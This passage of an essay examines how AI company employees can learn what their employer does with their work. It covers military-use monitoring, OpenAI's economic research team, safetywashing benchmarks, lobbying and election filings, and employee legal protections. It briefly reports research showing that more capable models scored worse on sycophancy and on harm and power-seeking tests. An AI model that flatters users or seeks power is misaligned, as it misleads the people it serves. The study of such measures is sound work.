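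Finally, the company could tell staff whether it has a right to audit use and what access that involves, since reading every request is very different from seeing only the total number or relying on the customer's word. Technical details of the monitoring may need to stay secret because they could help someone evade it. But if the company cannot see how the military uses its model, saying so would be very informative to the people who build it while revealing very little to an enemy.

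The Pentagon has some grounds for resisting disclosure. If its concessions to one supplier become public, the next supplier will ask for them too, and an adversary could learn from a detailed list of refused tasks what US forces can't do with a model. The first reason is weaker, because the department says it wants the same broad standard from everyone. The security risk is a good reason to describe prohibited uses in general terms, as OpenAI did.

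The Toda Peace Institute's *When the guardrails come off* proposes that AI developers publish reports on which safeguards they have included in their government contracts and which they have waived. It also proposes that independent technical bodies, whose members have security clearances, check that the safeguards work in classified settings. The reports would help employees learn what a contract permits. To learn what happened in a case like Minab, they would have to rely on the cleared inspectors, who might be able to say only whether the company's rules had been followed.

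## Whether researchers can judge the purpose of their safety work without this information

Safety researchers, like engineers whose models the military uses, often can't see what happens to their work. This matters more when more of the work's benefit depends on what other people do with it.

### The argument

A theory of change is the chain of steps by which someone expects a piece of work to produce its intended benefit. The argument that safety researchers can't check the whole chain runs as follows:

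1. The purpose of safety work is to reduce the risks from AI.
2. Part of its effect on those risks comes through policy.
3. The size and direction of that part depend on how the employer uses the work.
4. Researchers can't see how the employer uses it.
5. So researchers can't fully judge the effect of their work.

Few people would dispute the purpose of safety work, although researchers may have other reasons for taking the job. To illustrate the claim about policy, suppose a researcher builds a better test of whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. The direct technical benefit comes when the company runs the test, finds a problem and fixes the model before releasing it. This works even if nobody outside the company hears about the test.

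The test can also help pass or block a law that requires testing. A lobbyist might cite it to persuade lawmakers that mandatory testing is practical, or as proof that companies already test their models and need no law.

If the company publicises the test, the public may worry less about its models, which is good only if the models are as safe as people come to believe. The company may also gain a reputation for careful research, which makes it easier to hire people, win contracts and meet officials. Whether that reduces risk depends on what the company asks the officials for.

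Researchers can observe much of the direct benefit. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, a post by someone about to join a frontier developer's safety team, points out that a researcher's managers have to convince others that the work matters for the next system, and that they don't always succeed. But the researcher can usually find out whether they did by checking whether the next model includes the fix. The post also lists learning about the "bureaucratic and political processes" behind new systems as a benefit of the job. Those processes are mostly internal, so a researcher could understand them well without knowing that the company had met with a senator.

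Anthropic's staff could read its letters on SB 1047, so "can't see" is too strong as a general rule. The word "fully" also makes the conclusion modest, because nobody, including university researchers, can fully judge the effect of research on a technology that changes this quickly. The argument matters in practice only if the missing information could change what a researcher decides to do.

### An illustrative calculation

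This example uses invented numbers to show how information about lobbying could change a decision. It doesn't describe any real company.

A safety researcher thinks there is a 70% chance that her employer sincerely wants strong AI rules. The company then publishes a statement supporting a safety bill. A sincere company would publish such a statement with probability 0.9. An insincere one would do so with probability 0.6, since the statement costs little and makes the company look responsible. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives her new estimate:

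0.7 × 0.9 ÷ (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.63 ÷ 0.81 ≈ 78%

The statement barely changes her mind because an insincere company would probably have published it too.

Now suppose she could read the text that the company's lobbyists are privately giving to lawmakers. A sincere company's text would be strong with probability 0.8, which leaves room for compromises and careless drafting. An insincere company's text would be strong with probability only 0.1. If she reads the text and it is strong, her estimate rises to 97%. If it is weak, her estimate falls to 44%:

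0.778 × 0.2 ÷ (0.778 × 0.2 + 0.222 × 0.9) ≈ 44%

To decide whether to stay, she also needs to know what her work is worth in each case. Suppose its direct technical benefit is worth 2 units. The company's use of her work in policy adds 3 if the company is sincere and subtracts 5 if it isn't, because her research would then lend credibility to weak rules that may last for years. She could take another job worth 2, perhaps at a university, where her research would have the same direct benefit and no effect on policy.

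If p is the probability that the company is sincere, staying is worth 2 + 3p − 5(1 − p), or 8p − 3.

| What she has seen | Chance the company is sincere | Value of staying | Value of the other job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public statement only | 78% | 3.2 | 2 |
| Public statement and strong private text | 97% | 4.7 | 2 |
| Public statement and weak private text | 44% | 0.5 | 2 |

She should stay if she has seen only the statement, and leave if she has also seen weak text. The break-even point is 62.5%.

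She can also calculate the value of reading the text before she reads it. Reading it would change her decision only if the text is weak. There is about a 36% chance of that, and she would then gain 1.5 units by leaving. Reading the text is therefore worth about 0.36 × 1.5, or 0.53 units, roughly a sixth of what she expects from staying.

The result depends heavily on how sure she is at the start that the company is sincere. A colleague who starts 90% sure would still be 75% sure after reading weak text and would stay, so the text has no value to that colleague for this decision. The information matters most to people who are fairly confident in their employer but could change their minds.

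The assumed policy effects are also large for one person's work, because a lobbyist who loses one paper can usually cite another. If her work made only a tenth as much difference to policy, weak text would still make leaving the better choice, but reading the text would be worth about 0.05 units. The example also treats a company's sincerity as a single fact, but executives may disagree with each other, or want strong rules on testing and weak ones on liability.

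### OpenAI's economic researchers

Some of OpenAI's economists formed a view of how the company wanted to use their research, and at least two reportedly left because of it. The economists studied AI's effects on work and the economy, and lawmakers have few other sources on that subject with access to the same data.

The team once belonged to OpenAI's AGI Readiness group, which advised the company's leaders on preparing for artificial general intelligence. Miles Brundage, who ran the group, left in October 2024. His *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* said the economists were moving under Aaron Chatterji, the company's new chief economist. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI in a Bad Light*, WIRED later reported that Chatterji answered to Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs. If so, the executive in charge of influencing governments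 also had authority over research that governments might use.

Tom Cunningham, one of the economists, left OpenAI in September 2025. His farewell message to colleagues described a tension between doing serious research and serving as the company's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), which summarised WIRED's story. Landymore, in *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*, used the harsher phrase "propaganda arm".

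Four anonymous sources told WIRED that at least two members of the team had quit as OpenAI grew more guarded about publishing unwelcome findings. An economist who had worked with the company, also speaking anonymously, said it increasingly published work that glorified its technology.

After Cunningham left, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on Slack that the company should still talk about hard subjects. But he argued that OpenAI was also "an actor in the world" and that people expected it to take responsibility for outcomes. According to Landymore, he wanted the company to build solutions as well as publish research. A spokesman, Rob Friedlander, told WIRED that OpenAI had expanded its economic research since hiring Chatterji and that the team studied disruption as well as benefits.

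Neither reply settles the complaint, since a team can grow while its managers steer it away from certain topics. Kwon's principle makes sense for a problem that OpenAI can fix itself, but less sense for job losses, because workers and governments could prepare for those even if OpenAI had no solution.

The New York Times published more allegations in April 2026, which Saunders summarises in *What OpenAI Stopped Studying*. Anonymous sources told the reporter Jasmine Sun that Lehane had killed or sidelined research on five topics: AI's environmental impact, the gender gap among ChatGPT's users, the divide between urban and rural users, how ChatGPT steers people's career decisions, and long-run economic forecasts. Lehane told Sun on the record, "We want to do applied physics, not theoretical physics."

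That remark fits the claim that the company had moved away from some kinds of research, though it does not confirm the list. Saunders sees a pattern in the five topics, all of them politically awkward, but concedes that nobody outside the company knows what the studies would have found. Long-run forecasts for such a new technology may also be premature. The gender and urban-rural studies are harder to dismiss as theoretical, because they would have measured who already uses the product.

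Some evidence also supports OpenAI. In the same month it published *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026), which covers 921 occupations and 148 million American jobs. The study put 18% of jobs at high near-term risk from AI, according to National Review's *A More Nuanced Analysis of AI's Effect on Jobs*. OpenAI would be unlikely to have published that figure if it suppressed all bad news about employment. In November it released *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelance marketplace Upwork that found demand for freelance work shifting as AI use grows. The economists also write in OpenAI's *The “How” and “Why”* that their research covers layoffs and the distribution of economic power.

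OpenAI put the April jobs study in the "Global Affairs" section of its website, along with *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026), a September report by the economic research team. A web category is weak evidence of who controls the research, but it suggests that the company sees the research as part of its public policy work. An OpenAI job advert on a careers site run by the investor Thrive Capital described the team as a hub for "understanding and communicating" AI's economic implications. Applicants could learn from the advert that communication was part of the job, but not who would decide which findings to communicate.

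Cunningham's departure is well documented, but the public knows his own account of why he left only through WIRED's sources. He now works for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and his staff profile there, *Tom Cunningham*, confirms his old role. He had also worked on some of the research that critics consider too flattering. Landymore faults a September 2025 report on how people use ChatGPT, and Cunningham's list of publications includes a paper of that name, with Chatterji among his co-authors.

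The claim that the policy side influenced what the economists worked on is fairly well supported. Two news organisations each reported it from several sources, though they may share some of them, and Lehane defended the general approach. The stronger claim, that OpenAI hid particular findings because they were damaging, comes only from anonymous sources.

Publishing limits were an older grievance. eWeek and Landymore both quote Brundage's remark that it had become hard to publish on every important topic. They leave out that Brundage thought some limits were reasonable for a company and had helped write OpenAI's. The complaint was that the limits had become too restrictive for Brundage's own research plans, which is milder than an accusation of censorship.

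The economists could tell that something had changed because the limits affected their own papers. A safety researcher may get no such warning. If the company publishes a paper on model testing unaltered and a lobbyist then cites it against a testing law, the researcher's daily work doesn't change.

Selective publication can also change the effect of research the company does release. Suppose one economist finds that AI saves workers an hour a day, and another finds that firms use the hour to cut staff. If the company publishes only the first study, that paper is accurate but misleads lawmakers. The first economist can't correct this without knowing that the second study exists.

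### Safetywashing

Critics call misleading uses of safety work "safetywashing". Scholl adapted the term in *Safetywashing* (2022) from "greenwashing", in which a company makes itself look kinder to the environment than it is. Scholl gave the example of the oil company Chevron, which reportedly spent little on its small butterfly preserve and many millions advertising it. As the field of AI alignment attracted more money and attention, Scholl expected more people to exaggerate how much their projects helped. One AI company, for instance, had described its plan to train models to operate other software as the "safest path to general intelligence".

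Greenwashing can still do some good. Scholl guessed that hotel signs asking guests to reuse towels help the environment slightly, and accepted that some of the people who put them up care about it. Similarly, a safety researcher can be sincere and produce a useful result, and the company can still use it to suggest that its models are safer than they are.

The later paper *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) gave the word a narrower, measurable meaning: presenting a gain in general capability as progress on safety. For example, a larger model might score higher on a "truthfulness" test only because it knows more, and the company could then advertise a safety improvement without having done any work on safety.

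To find out which tests allow this, the researchers first gave each model a capability score. They applied principal component analysis to the models' results on standard benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics and reasoning, to find the weighted combination of results that varied most between models. For the 26 chat models, this one score captured about 71% of the variation. The researchers then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. They counted correlations below 40% as low, while ordinary capability benchmarks averaged 67.5%.

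| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of different groups | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Social stereotypes | 28.5% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Harm and power-seeking in text games | −49.9% |
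| Sycophancy | Repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

A higher score means a safer model on every benchmark, so the negative figures mean more capable models tended to behave worse. Ren and colleagues found that developers misuse such tests. They named Google DeepMind, which had reported results on one version of a bias benchmark as a measure of safety, even though scores on that version closely tracked capability.

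An improvement can still be worthwhile when the correlation is high. A model that repeats fewer medical myths is safer for someone asking about medicine, whatever the cause. The benchmark can also be useful for some purposes. One measure of calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy) tracked accuracy almost perfectly across different models, but it can still help researchers compare calibration methods on a single model. The models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones.

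Technical staff can check for this narrower kind of safetywashing without knowing anything about their company's lobbying. They need test scores from a range of models, and many of those scores are public. These scores don't help them detect the broader kind, in which the company uses sound research to win goodwill or weaken a law. A company could still use an evaluation that has no correlation with capability to argue against regulation.

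Dan Hendrycks, one of the researchers behind the benchmark study, replied to Scholl by recommending a questionnaire called an X-Risk Sheet for papers that claim to reduce existential risk from AI. The sheet was meant to make authors explain how their paper would do so. A critic in a related discussion objected that almost any AI paper can be connected to safety somehow, so the sheets might encourage more empty claims. An author who doesn't know how the company will use a paper in its policy work can also only describe on the sheet how it ought to be used.

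People disagree about whether research on catastrophic risks is useful for this kind of publicity. One commenter on Scholl's post said that the research was too strange to impress most people, and that a company could therefore win goodwill for less money in other ways. Another replied that it impresses the talented researchers AI companies want to hire. The first argument has weakened since then, because lawmakers now write bills about catastrophic risks and want to know which companies take those risks seriously.

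Governments can do something similar. *How the AI safety community can counter safety washing*, a rough outline for a longer essay, applies the term to the 2025 AI summit in Paris, where the official statement gave safety one paragraph and paired it with "trust". This use stretches the term to cover any official who mentions safety but does little about it. Scholl's meaning is more useful to employees because it concerns a gap between what a company presents and what it does, and they can look for evidence of that gap.

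### Objections

On one view, published safety research helps everyone, so its effect on policy doesn't depend much on who employs the researcher. Once a paper is public, rival developers can adopt its methods, regulators can build on them, and a senator's aide can quote the paper against the company that paid for it. Some people who regard AI companies' policy work as ordinary corporate lobbying still think technical safety work there is valuable, because companies want reliable products too. Brundage similarly thought some policy research was better done outside the industry, but he encouraged people to do safety work at OpenAI.

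This is a strong objection for research that is public and widely useful. In the illustrative calculation, that usefulness raises the direct benefit of the job. If the benefit is above 3.5 units, compared with 2 for the alternative, the researcher should stay even after reading weak text. Some critics doubt that the direct benefit is so large. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* argues, for example, that inspection and alignment techniques help companies turn models into products. This concern is serious, but researchers can assess it from technical work they can already see.

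The objection is weaker for work that stays inside the company. A developer chooses which results to release, and its most relevant findings may concern a model that outsiders can't examine. Nolan (2026) observed in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that, for now, AI developers alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. If a researcher's study of an incident stays private, the policy team may be the only people who ever describe it to lawmakers. The claim that the work's effect depends on the employer therefore holds for unpublished work, and partly for published work that makes sense only alongside results the company has withheld.

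*Specialists can reasonably trust their colleagues.* On this view, researchers can judge the purpose of their work even though they can't see the lobbying. Every large organisation depends on people relying on experts in other departments. Lobbyists cite experiments without rerunning them, and researchers shouldn't need to read every draft of a bill, since someone who tried to do both jobs would probably do both badly.

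Trusting a colleague can replace direct knowledge, but only if the colleague has the information and would share bad news. In the calculation, reports from a colleague who reads the private text and always describes it accurately are worth the full 0.53 units. If the colleague recognises and reports only half of the weak texts, the value falls to about 0.27. It falls to zero if the colleague says everything is fine whatever the text contains, even if that colleague is honest and well liked.

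Anthropic's leaked draft shows that even a chief executive may not have read the text. Other scientists can try to reproduce a published experiment and have a professional interest in finding errors, but nobody inside the company has a comparable interest in checking a private request to a legislator unless someone gives them the job. The objection succeeds where a knowledgeable person does that job and would tell the researchers about a problem. Otherwise the researchers are relying on a colleague's good character, which is some evidence of what the company is asking for, but much weaker evidence than a report from someone who has read the text.

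Even if researchers could read private lobbying text, they might learn little about the company's aims, because a weak clause could be a concession, a drafting error or an opening offer. Safety is also harder to measure than pollution. One reader of *Beware safety-washing* pointed out that anyone can look at a company's carbon emissions, but nobody knows for certain what the right approach to AI safety is. Experts who read Anthropic's draft line by line still disagreed about parts of it.

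The objection is that disclosure might not solve the problem, even if the premises are true. Suppose, in the calculation, that a sincere company writes strong text with probability 0.6 and an insincere one with probability 0.4. Weak text then lowers the researcher's estimate that the company is sincere from 78% to 70%. She stays whether the text is strong or weak, so reading it doesn't help her decide. For a single text to change her decision, an insincere company must be at least 2.1 times as likely as a sincere one to write weak text.

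That condition is hard to meet with a single draft and easier with several. With those same ambiguous probabilities, two weak texts on unrelated bills would lower her estimate to 61%, just below the break-even point. Two drafts of one bill would lower it less, because one careless lawyer could be responsible for both.

Some texts are also clearer than others. A researcher may struggle to say whether a threshold of 50 deaths or 100 reflects good faith, but can more easily notice that a company publicly promised to support outside audits and privately asked to delete them. The company may still have an innocent explanation, and an employee who has seen both documents can ask for it. The objection therefore shows that one leaked page does not reveal a company's motives, but there is still good reason to read the text alongside the company's promises and its explanation.

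*Many researchers wouldn't act differently.* A reader of *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* argued that the main reason to work at a frontier developer is that it offers more money and status than other jobs, but still thought such work defensible on altruistic grounds. If a researcher would lose more than 1.5 units in pay, friendships or interesting problems by leaving, even the weak text in the original calculation would not make leaving worthwhile.

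The argument assumes nothing about how researchers would behave. Researchers who would stay in their jobs regardless may still be unable to judge what their work achieves. But the objection that they would stay anyway does limit how much the missing information matters in practice. If nobody would ever act on it, giving it to staff would satisfy their curiosity and do little for safety.

The evidence suggests that some researchers would act on this information. Cunningham reportedly left OpenAI over how it used his team. According to Lovely, staff pressure over Leading the Future made OpenAI's president back down. Researchers could also take less drastic steps than leaving, such as asking the policy team to correct a misleading citation, adding a sentence to a paper's conclusion about what the results don't support, or choosing a project whose benefit depends less on the company's lobbying.

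This information would also help people deciding whether to join. In *Should you work at a frontier AI company* (2023, updated 2024), the careers organisation 80,000 Hours says its overall view is "it's complicated". The answer depends on the role, the company and the individual. Applicants can learn about the role and salary from the job description and offer, but they have to rely mostly on public statements to compare companies' effects on AI rules. In the illustrative calculation, such statements moved the estimate by only eight percentage points.

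## What public filings reveal to an employee

Employees can check some of what executives say about policy activity against public filings. American and European rules require AI developers to disclose part of this activity, and anyone can search most of the filings online for free. Lobbying and election rules apply to both private and listed companies, but most securities filings come only from companies that sell shares to the public.

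| Filing | Who files, and when | What it shows | What it omits | Private companies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US lobbying report | Companies with their own lobbyists, and outside firms, 20 days after each quarter | Spending, subjects, bills, bodies contacted, lobbyists | Side taken, wording proposed, officials met | Yes |
| US contribution report | The same organisations and each of their lobbyists, twice a year | Gifts to federal candidates and parties | Gifts to 501(c)(4) groups, and gifts by executives who aren't lobbyists | Yes |
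| California lobbying report | Companies that employ or hire lobbyists, within a month of each quarter's end | Spending, bills and agencies lobbied | Side taken, wording proposed | Yes |
| EU Transparency Register | Organisations that want to meet senior EU officials, at least once a year | Approximate spending, laws of interest, association memberships | Wording proposed | Yes |
| Federal election filings | PACs, super PACs and candidates, monthly or quarterly in an election year | Donors, their employers, recipients and amounts | Who funds a 501(c)(4) group that gives | Yes |
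| Form S-1 | A company preparing to sell shares to the public | Finances, ownership, risks | Most individual lobbying requests | Only if going public |
| Proxy statement and vote results | Listed companies, around each annual meeting | Shareholder proposals, the board's replies, votes | Most individual lobbying requests | No |

### Anthropic's lobbying report for spring 2026

Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for April to June shows what staff can learn from a public filing. Cimino, the head of federal affairs, signed it on July 20, the legal deadline. The company spent $1.97 million on lobbying that quarter, 26% more than in the previous one, according to Quartz.

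| Part of the report | What Anthropic entered |
|---|---|
| Issue areas | Computers, science and technology, defence, health, consumer safety, energy, labour |
| Broad subjects | AI legislation and standards, oversight, cybersecurity, export controls, military procurement, acceptable use policy, health care, energy, the workforce |
| Bills on chips and exports | MATCH Act, AI OVERWATCH Act, Chip Security Act |
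| Bills on defence and intelligence | Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act, Secure and Accountable Military AI Act, and the annual defence and intelligence authorisation acts |
| Bills on children | KIDS Act, GUARD Act |
| Bills on work | Workforce Transparency Act, Economy of the Future Commission Act, AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act |
| Other measures | Combat Emerging Threats to Critical Infrastructure Act, AI National Security Safeguards Act, the federal budget, a Commerce Department rule on AI exports |
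| Bodies contacted | House, Senate, White House Office, Commerce Department, Treasury |
| Lobbyists | Seven, all named |

Members of the current Congress had introduced at least 99 bills related to AI by October, according to a count that POGO cites. The report therefore narrows the search a good deal. But a researcher who reads every line of it still can't learn:

- which side Anthropic took on any bill
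- what wording it proposed, if any
- which lawmakers, aides or officials its lobbyists met
- how the lobbyists divided their time and money between subjects
- whether anyone agreed to what they asked for

The first two omissions matter most to someone trying to judge what the company wants. The report describes Anthropic's interest in the Secure and Accountable Military AI Act only as "provisions related to Artificial Intelligence", which adds nothing to the title. The law would have allowed the same entry whether the company supported the whole bill, opposed it, or asked a senator to delete one clause.

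An employee can sometimes guess a company's position on a bill from its public statements. Anthropic has long argued in public for strict controls on exports of advanced chips, so it probably wanted the export bills to be strong. Public statements are less helpful for a bill the company has never discussed.

The report also doesn't mention preemption or the Advanced AI Framework, which Anthropic began promoting in June. Lobbying on either would fit under "Artificial Intelligence Legislation, Regulations and Standards", but so would lobbying on almost any other AI policy. A discussion draft is especially easy to miss because it has no bill number. Anthropic's team last edited its draft bill on September 29. Politico published the full text of the draft on October 16, four days before the lobbying report for that quarter was due.

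In *Feeling the Elephant*, the newsletter writer cainhillier tried to chart who was lobbying on which AI issues, but found that companies group too many subjects together in their filings. In one report from late 2024, a firm that Microsoft had paid $60,000 listed AI in the same entry as cloud computing, supply chains, privacy and government surveillance. Searches by topic also returned many irrelevant filings. "Safety" could mean protecting children online or controlling dangerous AI, and most of the earlier filings on preemption concerned financial institutions. An employee will learn more by searching for the company's name and reading each report in full.

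### Comparing two quarters

Changes between reports can be more informative than a single report. In its first-quarter filing, Anthropic (2026) reported spending $1.56 million, listed three issue areas and cited three bills by number. Three months later it listed seven areas and cited 12 bills. It also added the Commerce Department, which imposed export controls on the company in June, and the Treasury to its list of agencies.

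Anthropic's first-quarter report lists lobbying on the annual defence bill and defence spending, and refers to the Pentagon's "acceptable use policy". The company was then disputing how the military could use Claude. From April 20, its staff could see from the report that it had raised the subject with Congress as well as the Pentagon, but not what it had asked Congress to do.

Neither report lists the Defense Department among the bodies contacted, even though Anthropic negotiated with it until late February. This is probably because the form covers only agencies that the company's lobbyists contacted, and executives who aren't registered lobbyists handled the negotiations. An employee therefore couldn't conclude from the omission that the company hadn't spoken to the department.

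The first-quarter report also lists the lobbyists' former government jobs. The second-quarter report leaves those fields blank, because a company has to fill them in only when it first reports a lobbyist. Benjamin Merkel, for example, was a White House liaison to the Senate until January 2025 and had earlier worked for Senator Patty Murray for about 12 years. Justin Maturo had worked at the Defense Department and for several House Democrats.

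### People and groups the reports miss

Under federal law, an employee counts as a lobbyist only if they contact covered officials more than once and spend at least 20% of their working time for that employer on lobbying over three months. A chief executive can phone a senator every week and stay well below 20%. Lansing (2026) notes in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* that Amodei had a private dinner with President Trump in September, where they reportedly discussed AI regulation. One dinner would not make Amodei a lobbyist under this definition, and he is not among the seven lobbyists in the spring report.

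The reports don't name policy staff who never contact officials, but the total should include some of their pay, because the law counts work done to prepare for a lobbying contact, including background research. If a safety researcher spends two days preparing test results for a meeting with senators, the company should count the cost of those two days as lobbying, though the researcher might not know that.

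Outside lobbying firms file their own reports. In January 2026, one firm registered four lobbyists to work for Anthropic on "Issues relating to safety, development and use of artificial intelligence", according to a record from the Clerk of the House of Representatives. Another firm, Aquia Group, reported $240,000 from Anthropic over four filings, according to congress.wiki, a site that compiles lobbying data. The subjects it listed included the GAIN AI Act, a bill on chip exports. Congress.wiki also shows one filing from a third firm, Navigators Global, that lists no spending or government bodies.

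These firms' reports are worth reading because they sometimes name a bill that the company's own report leaves out. Anthropic's total should already include the firms' fees, so adding them would probably count them twice. Totals may not be comparable between companies, because Anthropic uses the lobbying law's definition of lobbying, while other companies may use tax law definitions that include some lobbying of states and the public.

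Trade associations report what they lobbied on but not which members wanted it. If TechNet lobbies against a testing requirement, an engineer at a member company can't tell whether their employer asked for that, objected or didn't take part in the decision.

All this information also arrives late. A lobbyist who met a senator on April 1, 2026, did not have to report that quarter's activity until July 20, 110 days later. By then the committee may have finished with the bill they discussed. The record may be incomplete even after the deadline, because some reports appear late. Issue One added $740,000 to its second-quarter total when a TikTok company's report appeared on the Senate's website after the others.

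### Where the company's side is public

California doesn't require a company to state its position in its lobbying reports either. But the legislature's bill analyses usually list the organisations that have registered support or opposition, so an employee can look up the bill as well as the company. The lists miss companies that ask for amendments privately and never register a position.

Colorado requires professional lobbyists to disclose whether they support a bill, oppose it, want to amend it or are only monitoring it. A similar rule for Congress would close the most serious gap in the federal reports and require little work from companies, which already know their own positions. It would not reveal the wording they propose, and "amend" could mean either strengthening a bill or gutting it.

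In the European Union, registration is formally voluntary, but a company needs it to meet commissioners and other senior officials. The European Commission publishes the date and subject of each of these meetings and the commissioner or office involved. These records are much more precise than an American report that lists only "Senate". People also have a legal right to request documents from EU institutions, including papers a company has submitted, although officials can redact them.

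Americans can request documents from federal agencies under the Freedom of Information Act, which The Intercept used to obtain the Pentagon contracts. If a company emails proposed wording to the Commerce Department, an employee can at least ask for the email. The act doesn't cover Congress, so if the company sends the same wording to a senator, only the company or the senator's office can release it.

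### Following the political money

Anthropic registered an employee-funded PAC, AnthroPAC, on April 3, 2026, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) reported. The PAC planned to give to candidates from both parties. Any employee, whether or not they contributed, can look up which candidates received the money.

Election filings also give the employer and occupation of people who donate more than $200 to a candidate or committee. Reporters used these records to identify the OpenAI researchers who opposed Leading the Future. The filings list the Brockmans' donations under their own names, which is accurate but doesn't show whether an executive's personal gift also serves the company.

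A company's gift to a 501(c)(4) group is harder to trace. Earle (2026) reported in the New York Post article *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* that Anthropic had given Public First Action a second $20 million in late July. Public First Action is a 501(c)(4) group, not a super PAC as Earle calls it, so it doesn't have to name Anthropic as a donor. Staff knew of the first $20 million because the company had announced it.

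Public First Action also gave $3 million to a PAC backing Alex Bores, according to Earle. The PAC's filings would name only Public First Action, so an employee could connect the money to Anthropic only by already knowing who funded the group. Even then, the employee couldn't tell which donor's money went to the PAC. The group's annual tax return won't help much, because the public copy can omit donors' names and the 2026 return may not appear until late 2027.

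Lobbyists file contribution reports twice a year, but these add only a little information. They cover gifts to candidates and parties from the company, its PAC and its registered lobbyists. Amodei's $1 million gift to a super PAC appears in election filings instead.

### Anthropic's S-1

A company that wants to sell shares to the public in the United States normally files a Form S-1, which describes its business and the risks of investing in it. Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had submitted a draft confidentially to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The public version appeared on October 26.

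In the filing, Anthropic tells investors that it has taken part in political processes, "including through contributions, advocacy, or support of political organizations", and will probably continue. It warns that its engagement with policymakers and its public positions could lead to "political backlash". Stanciuc (2026) covered this warning in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*. Anthropic also says it has supported rules that could raise its own costs or slow its growth compared with competitors.

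Anthropic states in its S-1 that it expects to keep asking for regulation. This is better evidence than a blog post would be, because investors can sue over false or misleading statements in an S-1. But the same legal risk encourages companies to list every possible problem in general terms. The passages on political activity that Lansing quotes don't name a bill, a recipient or an amount. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found much of the document repetitive boilerplate and thought it played down the dangers of AI.

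A company that lists on a stock exchange won't automatically provide better information about its lobbying. Listed companies must tell investors about matters important to the business, but the SEC doesn't require them to itemise their political spending. Congress has repeatedly used spending bills to stop the SEC from finalising a rule that would.

### Shareholder proposals

Shareholders of a listed company can propose that it publish a fuller account of its lobbying. They typically ask it to disclose its payments to trade associations and 501(c)(4) groups and to explain how management and the board approve them. If the company agreed, its staff would learn about some of the money that the lobbying reports leave out. Shareholders do not usually ask for the wording sent to lawmakers.

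Under SEC rules adopted in 2020, employees can file shareholder proposals if they have held at least $2,000 of voting stock for three years, $15,000 for two or $25,000 for one. Companies must publish the voting results within four business days of the meeting. The votes are normally advisory, so a board can ignore even a majority, though this may annoy large investors.

At Microsoft's 2021 shareholder meeting, about 38% of votes supported a proposal for a report on whether the company's lobbying matched its stated policies. A safety researcher would want to know much the same thing. The vote came before the recent growth in AI lobbying, so it is weak evidence of how investors would vote now.

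Microsoft gives each share one vote. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls about 61% of the votes, so a shareholder proposal he opposes can't receive more than about 39%. If such a proposal received 15% of all votes, it would have won about 38% of the votes he doesn't control. Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold roughly half of the votes at Alphabet. A low total at either company can therefore hide substantial support among other investors, which is easier to see once the founders' votes are excluded.

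Anthropic's founders would have similar control. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven co-founders will hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters. Other employees will receive a special class of stock that carries votes only on certain matters. A proposal for more disclosure could still embarrass Anthropic's leaders or start a discussion, but it couldn't win a majority against the founders' votes.

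Shareholders may also find it harder to get proposals onto the ballot. In November 2025 the SEC's staff said that for the coming proxy season it would stop giving its view on most companies' reasons for excluding proposals. This review had been a check on companies that wanted to leave out an awkward proposal, although shareholders can still go to court.

### Policy pages and consultation responses

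Documents that a company publishes voluntarily often explain its position best. When a working group appointed by California's governor released a draft report on frontier AI in March 2025, Anthropic published its response. The company agreed that developers should disclose how they protect models from theft and test them for national security risks. It noted that no law then required frontier developers to have a safety policy, and said governments could improve transparency in a "light-touch way that does not impede innovation".

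An employee can learn more about Anthropic's reasoning from that page than from any of its lobbying reports. But the page doesn't include proposed legal text, and "light-touch" could describe many different laws. It also doesn't mention the stronger draft of SB 53 that Amodei says Anthropic wrote.

Responses to formal US government consultations tend to be more specific. When a federal agency proposes a rule, it normally publishes the comments it receives, in which companies often suggest exact changes. Comments sent in reply to a published notice generally don't count as lobbying contacts, so an employee who checks only the lobbying reports may miss the clearest statement of what the company wants.

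Published positions can also change while legislators are considering a bill. In a July 2024 letter, Anthropic offered conditional support for SB 1047, and by late August it cautiously backed the amended bill. Lansing, however, wrote that Anthropic "publicly opposed" the bill, linking to an article about the July letter. To work out which side a company took, an employee has to match each statement to the version of the bill at the time.

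## Legal protection for employees who ask, object or disclose

An employee who compares public filings with what executives have said may find a contradiction. They can then ask about it inside the company, object in public, or give documents to officials or the press. These three acts carry very different legal risks.

In nearly every US state, a private company can dismiss an employee for any reason or none, unless a law or contract forbids it. The First Amendment rarely helps, because it limits the government rather than private employers. To be protected, an employee therefore needs a specific law that covers what they did.

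### Asking inside the company

No general US law gives employees a right to know what their employer is lobbying for, or stops a company from punishing someone for asking. The main exception is the National Labor Relations Act of 1935, which protects employees who act together over pay and working conditions, even if they have no union. It probably protects five engineers who jointly ask whether a new military contract will change their duties, but probably not one engineer who asks which clause the company wants to delete from a bill.

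The act also excludes supervisors and managers. A senior researcher who directs other people's work may therefore have no protection under it, although executives are more likely to listen to that researcher than to a new engineer.

### Objecting in public

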